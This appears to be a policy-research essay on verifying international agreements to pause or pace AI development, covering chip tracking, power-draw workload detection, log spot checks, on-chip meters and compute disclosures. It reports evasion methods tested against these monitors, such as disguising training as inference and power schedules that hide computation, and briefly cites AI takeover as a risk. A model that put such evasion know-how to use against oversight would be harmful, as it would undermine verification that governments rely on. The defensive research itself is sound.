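A government that wanted a crude halt to AI development would begin by counting chips. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count its chips and install security cameras to catch anyone moving them out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could start this immediately if operators let the inspectors in. They would rather track chips than search for suspicious buildings, partly because several modest data centres can train one model together over long-distance connections. Inspectors could compare their count with the total from manufacturers' shipping records.

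Operators would then switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Inspectors would need only a simple meter and a camera, because a chip without power draws no current. They would not have to interpret what the chip is doing.

Barnett and his co-authors graded such measures by technological readiness. They gave a "high" rating, meaning no technological hurdles, to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres periodically and monitoring them continuously. They rated gathering all AI chips into declared data centres "medium" because it would take significant practical effort.

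Governments could also stop the supply of new chips, which depends on very few companies. Besides ASML and TSMC, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only makers of the special memory that AI chips need. A rival country could confirm from satellite images and electricity use that a factory had closed, so Barnett and colleagues rate this measure "high" too. David Krueger, who prefers this method, recommended it to Canadian MPs, according to openparliament.ca.

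The value of halting chip production depends on how many chips are already running. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues thought a halt might delay dangerous AI by decades if the necessary hardware did not exist yet. They also cited a forecast that the world's AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If it has grown at that rate, there is now about five times as much as when they wrote, and the hardware needed for dangerous AI is more likely to exist already.

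The main drawback of a crude stop is that it also stops useful work. If inference still makes up about 90 per cent of a large cloud company's AI work, as in the Amazon estimate that Sastry and colleagues cited, switching off a whole data centre stops nine times as much ordinary service as training. Closing the chip factories would also cut off new processors for phones and laptops. Inspectors could instead let factories keep making approved designs, but Barnett and colleagues rate factory inspections only "medium".

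### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rule, keeping new chips from going anywhere unmonitored, and finding existing chips that are hidden. They think existing means can solve the first two, because in the worst case governments can shut down the data centres and the chip factories. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for dangerous AI falls.

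Their figures come partly from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It also located the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the chips, concentrating on the largest sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave around a million unaccounted for.

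Satellite images can reveal large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling towers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

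Those results are for sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They add that their 10,000-chip figure for open sites is based on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public research.

How much this matters depends on the limit that governments choose. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at full speed. The table shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach two training limits at that speed. In practice, the clusters would be slower.

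| Hidden chips | Time to 10²⁴ operations (the limit in MIRI's draft agreement) | Time to 10²⁶ operations (the reporting level in President Biden's order) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 4 months | About 32 years |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | About 3 years |
| 10,000 | About 28 hours | About 4 months |

Satellites would therefore help greatly in enforcing a limit at 10²⁶ operations, but they could easily miss a container of chips used to break a limit at 10²⁴. Enforcing the lower limit would depend on tracking chips from the factory and on informants.

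Tracking also reduces how much inspectors have to search. If they follow every new chip, they only have to look for hidden ones once, when the agreement begins. Each year without tracking adds more chips that somebody will have to trace later. This is a strong reason to start tracking before anyone decides on a pause, and tracking requires no new kind of chip.

### Telling permitted work from forbidden work

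An inspector walking through a working data centre cannot tell by looking whether the chips are training a model or serving customers (inference), and so cannot tell permitted computation from forbidden computation. Instruments can do better, because each kind of work affects the electricity a chip draws differently. As Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) explain in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, both training and inference pass data forward through the model to produce an output, but in training the chip then works backwards to calculate how each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, should change, and updates them.

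A rule against all training would only need instruments that can detect those extra steps. Enforcing the AI Futures Project's rule on compute shares would require someone to read the code or the results, because measuring electric current is unlikely to show whether an experiment is for safety or capabilities. Better instruments could therefore make a pause on training less disruptive without making the subtler forms of pacing enforceable.

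### Logs and repeated samples

IFP's spot checks, which repeat a sample of a data centre's jobs, need reliable records to compare with the results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes Yonadav Shavit's version. During training, each chip regularly saves a copy of the model's weights and calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. The hashes go to a server that the inspector trusts. Later, the inspector picks a stretch of the training run at random. A trusted computer repeats that stretch from one saved copy and checks that the result matches the next saved copy.

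The inspector doesn't have to repeat much of the recorded work. If 1 per cent of the records are false and repeating the work always exposes a false record, the chance that 300 random checks find no false records is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. Someone who falsified only one record in ten thousand would probably escape detection, but could hide much less work that way.

The operator also has to account for the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the inspector can confirm 95 per cent of them, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At full speed, the chips could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time, which exceeds MIRI's proposed limit but is only about 1 per cent of 10²⁶. The inspector therefore needs almost complete records to enforce a strict limit, but can tolerate gaps if the limit is much higher.

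The hard part is finding a computer that both sides trust. The repeated work may include a company's most valuable code, and the United States and China would each suspect the other of tampering with the chips that run it. Scher and Thiergart think building a data centre both sides trust, perhaps in a neutral country, might take years of collaboration. Layers of ordinary security might let the two countries use chips that neither fully trusts, but this is an open question.

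An operator's own records could also leave work out. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes an independent record of all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, which would give inspectors raw evidence to compare with the declared jobs. The method covers only clusters that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a similar limit on monitoring inference. Because running a model takes relatively few chips, inspectors could be confident only if they monitored virtually every relevant cluster.

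### Measurements from outside the chip

Chips already report their power use and temperature, but the operator controls the software that reads those sensors and could falsify the figures. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. It senses the magnetic field from the current, so the operator's software cannot change the probe's readings.

They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their detector sorted these into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the update at the end of each step, which depends mostly on memory speed and so leaves a distinct, quieter pattern in the current.

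Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. They tested the detector on each disguise after showing it only the other three. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time, and the hardest one between 48 and 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. An extra rule raised this to at least 98 per cent. However, they had designed the rule for that disguise, and a real inspector might not know what to look for. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

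In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried to detect disguised workloads without using any examples of them. Kimpson used the same kind of probe to record 23.4 hours of GPU current while the hardware was idle, running inference or training. The detector learned only what permitted work looks like, which in this experiment meant idling and inference, and flagged anything that didn't look like it as suspicious.

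Kimpson cut the recordings into short windows. The detector flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained forbidden training, including training hidden by five different strategies. In a second test, the detector ran continuously while the operator switched between declared inference and hidden training. It detected all 188 training episodes, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

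These results depend on reference recordings that are complete and contain only permitted work. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the hardware was idle, which an inspector would notice at once. Secret training during the recording is more dangerous because the inspector would have no sign of it. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording permitted work, the detector can learn to treat training as normal. It may then miss later training and still raise no alarms on declared work.

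Inspectors might prevent this by checking the code while they make the recordings. Scher and Thiergart suggested something similar in 2024. The operator would give inspectors temporary access to code running on harmless data, and the inspectors would use the measurements to recognise the same work later, when it ran on secret data. A data centre that introduced a new product would probably need a new recording, because the detector would not recognise the product as permitted. The equipment would reduce the number of inspectors needed, but some would still be required.

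The test detected all 188 episodes, but the method could still miss up to about 1.6 per cent of similar ones, and a government with years to prepare might find a disguise unlike any of the five tested. The false-alarm rate is based on a single alarm. If each chip in a 10,000-chip data centre raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run involves many chips at once, but somebody would have to test how well that works in a real data centre.

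A real data centre also behaves differently from a card running alone. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) points out that a single card never pauses to exchange data with other cards, while a meter for the whole building measures the combined demand of many cards. The study had to use simulated readings because companies keep the real ones private. The companies whose leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier" could easily give researchers some of those readings.

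Recognising the kind of work is also easier than measuring the amount. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated β, the largest amount of hidden computation that power readings cannot rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity. A β of 0 would mean that the readings rule out all hidden work. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, β was 1.16 in the worst case, so the readings alone ruled out very little. One schedule designed to evade the meter could hide computation equal to at least 41 per cent of capacity.

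Kimpson and colleagues also considered an inspector who could repeat the declared work under known conditions. With this assumption and the tightest of their other restrictions, β fell to 0.059. This is close to the 5 per cent of unexplained chip-hours in the earlier example, so it might be good enough for a limit at 10²⁶ operations but not for one at 10²⁴. Power readings and repeated samples therefore work much better together, but combining them still requires a computer that both sides trust.

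### Meters and licences inside the chip

A meter inside the chip would count operations directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but engineers built them to find faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's basic software. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a meter but also the easiest to cheat.

Two other designs would be harder to defeat. One puts a separate security processor beside the AI chip, inside an enclosure that erases its secret keys if anybody breaks in. The processor monitors the data and instructions going in and out, and can produce a record of how much computation took place. Engineers can concentrate their protection on one box, but the whole design fails if that box is compromised. Nobody has published a measurement of how much this design would slow the chip.

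The other design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each able to stop some essential function. James Petrie, who proposed it, estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of an H100. Ansari suspects that the blocks would have to be larger, because protection against physical attacks also takes space.

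A licence uses the meter to limit how much a chip can compute. The chip produces a random number, and the licensing authority returns a signed message containing that number and an allowance of operations. The chip checks the signature against a key fixed in its circuits. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. The allowance falls as the chip works, and when it reaches zero the chip stops or slows down. One proposal from RAND, an American research organisation, would cut an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal speed.

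A licence of this kind limits how much computing a chip can do but doesn't reveal what the computing is for. An owner could use the allowance to serve customers or to train models, so an authority that wanted to allow only one of these would still need logs or measurements. Licences would be more useful for a complete stop, because they could switch off chips that inspectors can't reach. But they would work only on chips that have the feature, and almost all of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch counted presumably don't.

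### Twenty mechanisms sorted by readiness

In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is much easier to build than a secure one.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records; rough power monitoring; physical inspections; export controls; classifying workloads when the operator cooperates |
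| Near term, needing engineering but no basic research | A registry of chips; identity checks on customers; software that checks a chip's location; classifying workloads when the operator may cheat |
| Needs research and development, with no working prototype | On-chip meters; cryptographic proof of what a training run did; off-switches built into chips |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments sign; chips with built-in limits on their connections to other chips |

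Most of the mechanisms usable now provide rough monitoring or rely on a government's power over its own companies. Ansari found that the mechanisms most needed to verify a treaty (on-chip meters, proof of training and built-in off-switches) all still require research and development.

Ansari based the ratings on published work and did not test any equipment. One rating already looks dated. In April Ansari wrote that nobody had systematically tested workload classification against deliberate evasion, but several researchers have done so since. Their results suggest that outside measurements are advancing faster than the other tools a treaty would need. Nobody has run comparable experiments on the equipment inside the chip.

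Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful, based on similar facts. They agree that most verification methods need years of research but argue that giving inspectors access can often replace technology, as it would in MIRI's draft agreement. The mechanisms Ansari finds missing are essential only if governments want to keep many chips running and have few foreign inspectors on site. The disagreement is therefore partly about what the two countries would tolerate, which engineers cannot settle.

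The level of security needed also depends on who might cheat. Ansari thinks existing techniques can deal with a company that wants to avoid fees or reporting, since it would mostly attack software. A state has laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips one at a time would be prohibitively expensive. The bigger danger is that a state might insert a flaw during design or manufacture that would affect every copy. Ansari recommends making chips that show signs of tampering rather than trying to make one nobody can break into. Inspectors could then examine a sample of chips, much as nuclear inspectors check seals.

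### How long the missing tools would take

Scher and Thiergart list mechanisms that need work long before anyone uses them. The table combines their list with their other estimates and one that Ansari cites.

| Tool | Estimated lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and inspecting declared data centres | Can start at once, given access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Outside measurements, with temporary access to code | Less than 2 years to develop, plus months to years to mass-produce the equipment | Scher and Thiergart |
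| A secure processor and enclosure added to existing chips or servers | 1 to 3 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| New chips with stronger security | 2 to 5 years, including the time to replace most older chips | Scher and Thiergart |
| Meters built into new chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to become widespread | Ansari |
| Chips that can run models but not train them | At least 2 years, plus mass production | Scher and Thiergart |
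| A data centre that both sides trust | Possibly years of collaboration | Scher and Thiergart |
| Protection of model weights against the most capable states | Possibly many years | Scher and Thiergart |

Protecting model weights is on the list because it may be the only way to monitor inference. Inspectors can watch a dangerous model if it exists in only a few guarded data centres, but once somebody steals a copy, they have to watch every place that could run it. The list also includes tracking existing chips and the supply chain, where starting early matters more than inventing new technology. Whether engineers can make a chip that is useless for training is disputed.

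The two estimates for new chips are far apart. If a well-funded project began now, MIRI's figures would put secure new chips in most data centres between the end of 2028 and the end of 2031. The estimate Ansari cites would put widespread meters between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Much of the gap comes from different assumptions about how quickly new chips will outnumber old ones. If the world's AI computing power grows tenfold in two years, chips made before the switch to secure ones would make up only a tenth of it, which favours the shorter estimate. But that tenth would still be more than enough for a forbidden training run, so inspectors would have to find the old chips and either retrofit them or switch them off.

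All these estimates are rough. Scher and Thiergart made theirs in November 2024, but the lead times start only when somebody funds the work, and hardly anyone has. Outside measurements are a partial exception. Convincing experiments appeared within about two years, even though few people work in the field, but putting thousands of reliable probes into working data centres is a much larger job.

Some of that engineering has begun. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME in August, describes a small group of engineers trying to make a slowdown possible. Amodo, one of the firms in the field, supplied the chip that Gargiulo and Kulp measured. According to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company is building a pilot system that repeats samples of declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Devices on the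 network cables copy the traffic so that the repeated work can be compared with what the chips sent. Amodo is also working on power analysis and on ways to wipe a chip's memory, which would remove anything hidden there.

The pilot is much closer to a tested prototype than any of the on-chip mechanisms Ansari lists. It does not yet show what would happen in a data centre with thousands of racks and an operator who wants to cheat. Amodo expects progress to come in steps and wants to combine its equipment with audits, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

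Some of the delay comes from a lack of standards. In the talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, the researcher Onni Aarne said that much of the technology a chip would need to prove facts about itself already exists in some form, but that nobody has standardised it. Governments cannot require equipment, or agree on it with each other, until a standard specifies exactly what it must do. Engineers could write such a standard now for location checks or outside meters, without waiting for a new generation of chips.

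## Whether tools can be designed before the rule is known

Engineers writing a standard for a meter have to decide what it will measure. Amodo describes the goal of verification as the "optionality" to prove claims about AI development instead of trusting a developer's word. One example it gives is the claim that a set of chips is running inference and not training. Proving that claim would be enough to enforce a ban on training, but it would not help a government that allows training up to a limit, which needs to know how much training took place.

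The case for building first depends on much of the equipment being useful under whichever rule a government picks. One way to test this is to work out what inspectors would need under each of four likely rules.

### Four rules compared

A total stop would require owners to switch off every AI chip. Inspectors can easily check that a chip draws no power, so nearly all the error would come from hidden chips. At full speed, fewer than 400 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in a month, and about 39,000 could perform 10²⁶. Those are roughly one in 50,000 and one in 500 of the chips that Epoch AI counted. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000 chips, though they would probably belong to many owners.

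A cap on training compute would limit how many operations companies could use to train a model. Inspectors would have to add up all the operations used for each model, including those run at different sites and times. Scher and Thiergart would leave out data centres that are too small to matter. But because companies can combine smaller sites, inspectors might have to monitor even those with about 5,000 chips.

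The larger a company's computing capacity, the smaller the share of its work that inspectors could leave unexplained under such a cap. A company with a million H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁷ operations in a month at full speed. Inspectors would have to account for at least 96 per cent of those operations if the cap were 10²⁶, and 99.96 per cent if it were 10²⁴. They would have to account for even more in practice, because a company could spread a forbidden run over several months.

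Lawmakers would also have to define training. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, discusses the shift in compute from a model's initial training to running the model. He argues that the consequences depend on whether the extra inference serves outside users or becomes part of a more complex training programme inside the company. For example, a company may have a model produce millions of practice answers and then use them to train its successor. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the compute used to produce those answers counts towards the cap, and a meter designed before that decision might measure the wrong thing.

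An inference-only rule would let companies run approved models but not train any. Inspectors wouldn't have to count operations, but they would have to confirm that every output came from an approved model. They could also use physical limits that no other rule needs. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections to each other and very slow connections to everything else. If a model has a trillion one-byte weights and the outside connection carries 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update of the weights would take about 28 hours, while sending a page of text would take well under a second. Developers could partly get around this limit by compressing the updates and sending them less often.

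This rule leaves little room for error. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, which would erase a newly trained version of a model before anyone could copy it all elsewhere. Inspectors could also recompute enough of the outputs to cut the capacity for smuggling out data to below 0.01 per cent. The post estimates that either measure alone would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to find a way round it unless AI greatly sped up their research.

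A cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities research would allow both training and inference. Inspectors would need to know a company's total compute, including any chips it rents, and the purpose of each job, which would be the main difficulty. They could tolerate an error of several percentage points, because a company that used 20 per cent under a 15 per cent cap would still do much less of this research than it would with no cap.

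| Tool | Total stop | Cap on training compute | Inference only | Cap on research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inspectors with access, and protected whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Logs of jobs, with samples repeated | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Check that chips draw no power | Yes | No | No | No |
| Count of operations for each model | No | Yes | No | No |
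| Slow outside connections and memory wipes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Judgement of what research is for | No | No | No | Yes |

Governments could start on the top two rows without knowing the rule, and on the third if they expect to allow any AI work at all. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute, its division between training and inference, and the location of chips among the things that people could already verify or would soon be able to.

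Much of the second row needs no new technology. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* lists 28 ways to check limits on research while leaving open which research to forbid. One is to pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, having paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Another is to station auditors permanently inside AI companies, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. The auditors would eventually need to know what to look for, but a government could hire and train them before deciding which research to forbid.

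### A shared record of how companies use their chips

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed a more ambitious common foundation, verified compute allocation disclosures. AI companies would regularly report how they divide their compute among different kinds of work, and outside auditors would check the reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of pacing AI, short of shutting off the chips, needs these disclosures.

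His main reason is that a company could evade almost any rule by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. Suppose a rule lets researchers automate their work only with older models. Auditors would have to check that no internal job runs a newer model, that the company isn't getting the same help through its own public service or a competitor's, and that it has no hidden chips. A company could also evade a rule that required safeguards by switching them off on hidden machines.

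Lifland also thinks a slowdown should limit both research and large training runs. If companies could keep improving their methods while they waited to train, they would accumulate unused improvements, and capabilities might jump when training resumed. China could also steal the improvements in the meantime. A government that accepted this argument would need to know about small experiments, which it could ignore if it regulated only the largest runs.

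A week later, Lifland's colleagues Larsen and Dean (2026) published a plan for the reports in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. Each company would keep a database of every job run on its chips, with the type of chip and the hours used. An entry for a research job would also name the job's owner and point to its code and data, any other jobs it started, and any AI agent that launched it. An entry for inference would record which model ran, how much text it processed, and whether the company later trained on the results.

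The company would convert these hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100, because chips differ greatly in speed. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Research that helped both safety and capabilities would count as capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company with no limit, capabilities research takes 64 per cent of the compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent. Other research and filters against misuse take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent sits idle.

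On the plan's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that companies report every two weeks on perhaps 30 projects that they do not count as capabilities research. The projects would be chosen at random, with those using more compute more likely to be picked. If a company had mislabelled a tenth of the compute used by all such projects, there would be about a 96 per cent chance of at least one mislabelled project appearing in a report. A misleading description could still hide it, so Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the reports through a legal channel that punishes false statements. Auditors would compare each report with the work on the chips they can see, and look for chips that the report leaves out.

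They concede that the basic method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most that companies would use outside compute or label capabilities research as something harmless. They estimate that, with extra checks, auditors could keep the error to about 6 per cent even during a slowdown. If that means 6 per cent of the company's compute, a company that reported 15 per cent might be using 21 per cent.

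Larsen and Dean would use the reports to enforce a cap of 15 per cent on capabilities research, starting in January 2027. They roughly estimate that this would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. They expect that to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the year to arrange something more lasting. The audit error is also their own estimate, and they write that they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan.

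Most of the database would still be useful if a government chose a different rule. An auditor enforcing a training cap could add up the hours behind one model, and one enforcing an inference-only rule could look for research jobs. The sorting of research into capabilities and everything else is much less reusable, because only a cap on research requires it. Lifland's argument is therefore very strong for counting chips and keeping logs, but weaker for the published categories, which fit the rule his group prefers.

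Small details of a rule can also change what engineers need to build. On 8 December, California state senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would cap the share of compute that the largest developers spend on frontier research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill but point out that it counts operations and lets each company choose how to measure them. A company could choose a method and assign its chips so that its research looked as small as possible. The cap would start in April 2027, although the bill has not yet set the percentage, and independent checks of the companies' reports would not start until 18 months after the cap.

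MIRI researcher Naci Cankaya thinks rival states would need much more detail than a company's compute totals. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya imagines an agreement under which the United States and China run only approved models, ban certain uses, and keep their models' written reasoning readable. Knowing how many operations a training run took, or how much compute went to inference, would do little to show whether either country was complying. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give another example of an agreement, under which states deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the risks to international security.

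Cankaya would therefore record enough to identify every pass of data through a model. Devices on the network cables would give the inspector only a hash of each record. The operator would later have to enter a random sample of the records themselves into an isolated computer that reveals only what the two sides had agreed to disclose. If the rule changed, engineers could reprogram the checks without replacing the hardware.

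### When a tool favours one rule

Cankaya expects that what the United States and China can verify will largely determine which rules they discuss. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack 2025) likewise argues that investing in verification today can shape what is politically possible later. If so, engineers who choose what to build first also influence which rules governments can agree on, even if the engineers have no opinion about those rules.

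In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (1 December 2026), Elizabeth Lui warned against putting most technical and political bets on equipment that shows chips are running only permitted models, an approach she said was drawing growing interest. She does not think the equipment is useless or that work on it should stop. The alternative is to check that training stays within agreed limits, which she considers arguably more demanding, but it would let some training continue.

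Lui's example of the inference-first approach is Plan A, a scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029, AI research becomes public, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. According to the plan's *Executive summary*, countries would declare their computing infrastructure and pause all new training runs, probably using inference-only checks, and then negotiate for a long time before training resumed. Engineers would therefore work on inference-only checks first and on checks for training later.

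This order has several advantages. Inspectors can enforce a ban on training without deciding how much training is safe, and companies can keep serving customers in the meantime. Countries would also have a working agreement while they argued about the harder rule.

But suppose the two countries would accept a cap on training and not a complete ban. If engineers had built nothing but inference-only equipment, negotiators would have to choose between an unwanted ban and a cap that neither country could check. Plan A would run into a similar problem later, because it needs checks on training before the pause can end safely. According to the outline, a permanent pause would probably break down within a few years or decades. If that began to happen before the checks were ready, countries might resume training without them. They might also have to rewire data centres whose fast connections had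 been removed.

On the other hand, so few people work on technical verification that dividing them between two goals might leave both unfinished. Cankaya argues that a field with little time has to bet on some approaches instead of pursuing them all. Cankaya bets on devices that could check both inference and training, which would avoid part of the dilemma. Plan A's order seems sensible for installing equipment but is less sensible for research. The checks on training come last but may take the longest to develop, so somebody should be working on them now.

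An inference-only rule also assumes that running the approved models is safe. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that capability is increasingly moving from training to use, as developers let models compute for longer on each problem and connect them to other software. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for governing inference. Fifteen already have a commercial technical basis, but none was adequate against a highly capable state running its own models. A government that had bought only equipment that tells training from inference would have little to use against dangers from inference.

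### Hardware that leaves the rule open

Another approach is to install the hardware now and write the rule later, in software. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would do this with a secure processor and a tamper-resistant enclosure, which Ansari considered as one way to meter a chip. Scher and Thiergart explain that such a processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the operator's declared job, or control which other chips the chip can connect to. A government could start by limiting the size of training runs and later allow only inference, without replacing the processors.

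Flexibility makes the equipment harder to secure. An inspector can see that a cable is missing, but a processor that can enforce many rules needs more software, and each addition may contain a flaw. Cankaya accepts that the programmable parts of any verification system will inevitably give attackers more to attack, but would keep the recording devices as simple as possible and put the programmable part in an isolated room, with several computers checking each other's results.

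Both sides would also have to trust that nobody had sabotaged the processor in the factory, and Cankaya thinks nobody can yet prove this. Cankaya doubts that engineers will soon make a device that a highly capable state cannot tamper with, and so would rely on cameras, sensors and perhaps guards to watch the equipment. A flexible processor would therefore replace fewer inspectors than its supporters might hope, at least between rivals.

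Programmable limits also have a political drawback, because companies can inspect a fixed limit before they install it but would have to accept in advance whatever rule somebody later loads into a programmable one. People who worry about a switch inside the chip would object to this even more than to a fixed limit. Governments could require several parties to approve any new rule, but then one of them could block a change that the others considered urgent.

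Without published measurements, it is harder to say how much flexibility raises costs or reduces speed. Cankaya thinks companies and governments will accept added equipment only if it costs less than 10 per cent of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a $3 million rack, that means less than $300,000, and ideally less than $30,000. These are targets for Cankaya's own design, and a more secure processor might well miss them.

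### Thresholds that go out of date

Even if governments settled on a rule today, the right compute threshold might change before the equipment was ready. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier. If President Biden's order had stayed in force, its reporting threshold would have missed most of that year's Claude models.

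Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, although he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. He added that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models had typically been too high. A regulator who relied on such estimates might have believed the threshold still covered the strongest models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. MIRI's draft treaty used an estimate of three times. Suppose engineers start work now on equipment to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ operations and finish in three years. By then, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 4.6 × 10²³ operations at the sixfold rate, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴ at the threefold rate.

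A government can easily change the limit in a law, but the equipment may not be accurate enough to enforce the new one. Under a limit of 10²⁶ operations, inspectors can tolerate 5 per cent of unexplained work in a 10,000-chip data centre. But a month of that unexplained work is about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the limit governments would need after three years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency. Engineers who design for a fixed threshold should therefore aim for much more accuracy than it seems to require. A cap on the share of compute used for research is less affected, since auditors could measure 15 per cent just as well in three years, though a company would get more out of the same share.

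SB 27 may already have this problem. Its limits apply only to work on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The bill would also make companies wait before using a new model above that threshold to automate their research. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below the threshold can probably beat the older, larger models that companies could use after a wait of several months, so companies could do their research with small new models. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for models below the threshold.

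Some developers already use effective compute, a measure that accounts for better algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers it a better guide to capability than training compute alone, but would still review any threshold regularly. She reported that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests each time effective compute doubled. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, they alone would double effective compute about every four and a half months. A meter on a chip cannot measure these gains, so a regulator would have to test the models themselves. This is a reason to develop good tests alongside the hardware.

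Governments could also make a threshold last longer by restricting research on better algorithms, as MIRI's treaty would, but small experiments are very hard to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites a finding that about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. Its author, Aaron Scher, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. Larger experiments would be easier to detect, and developers need them because many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones.

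Scher guesses that a ban would cut the effort spent on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. If training efficiency improved sixfold each year, a run within MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations could match a model trained today with 10²⁶ operations in about two and a half years. If a ban made progress ten times slower, the same gain would take about 26 years. Engineers therefore need to know whether governments will restrict research before they can judge how long a given level of accuracy will be good enough.

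## Whether technical work speeds a decision or delays it

People who would build the tools first expect them to make governments more ready to decide. But David Krueger expects that waiting for engineers will add the years of design to the years that diplomacy takes. Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear tests, biological weapons and car exhausts, and the order of events in those cases is documented.

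### The 1958 Conference of Experts

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons and called on the other nuclear powers to do the same. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to hold a conference of scientists on how to monitor a test ban, before making any decision about a moratorium. They were asking for the technical design to come before the decision, but only as a specification on paper, the least demanding form of design.

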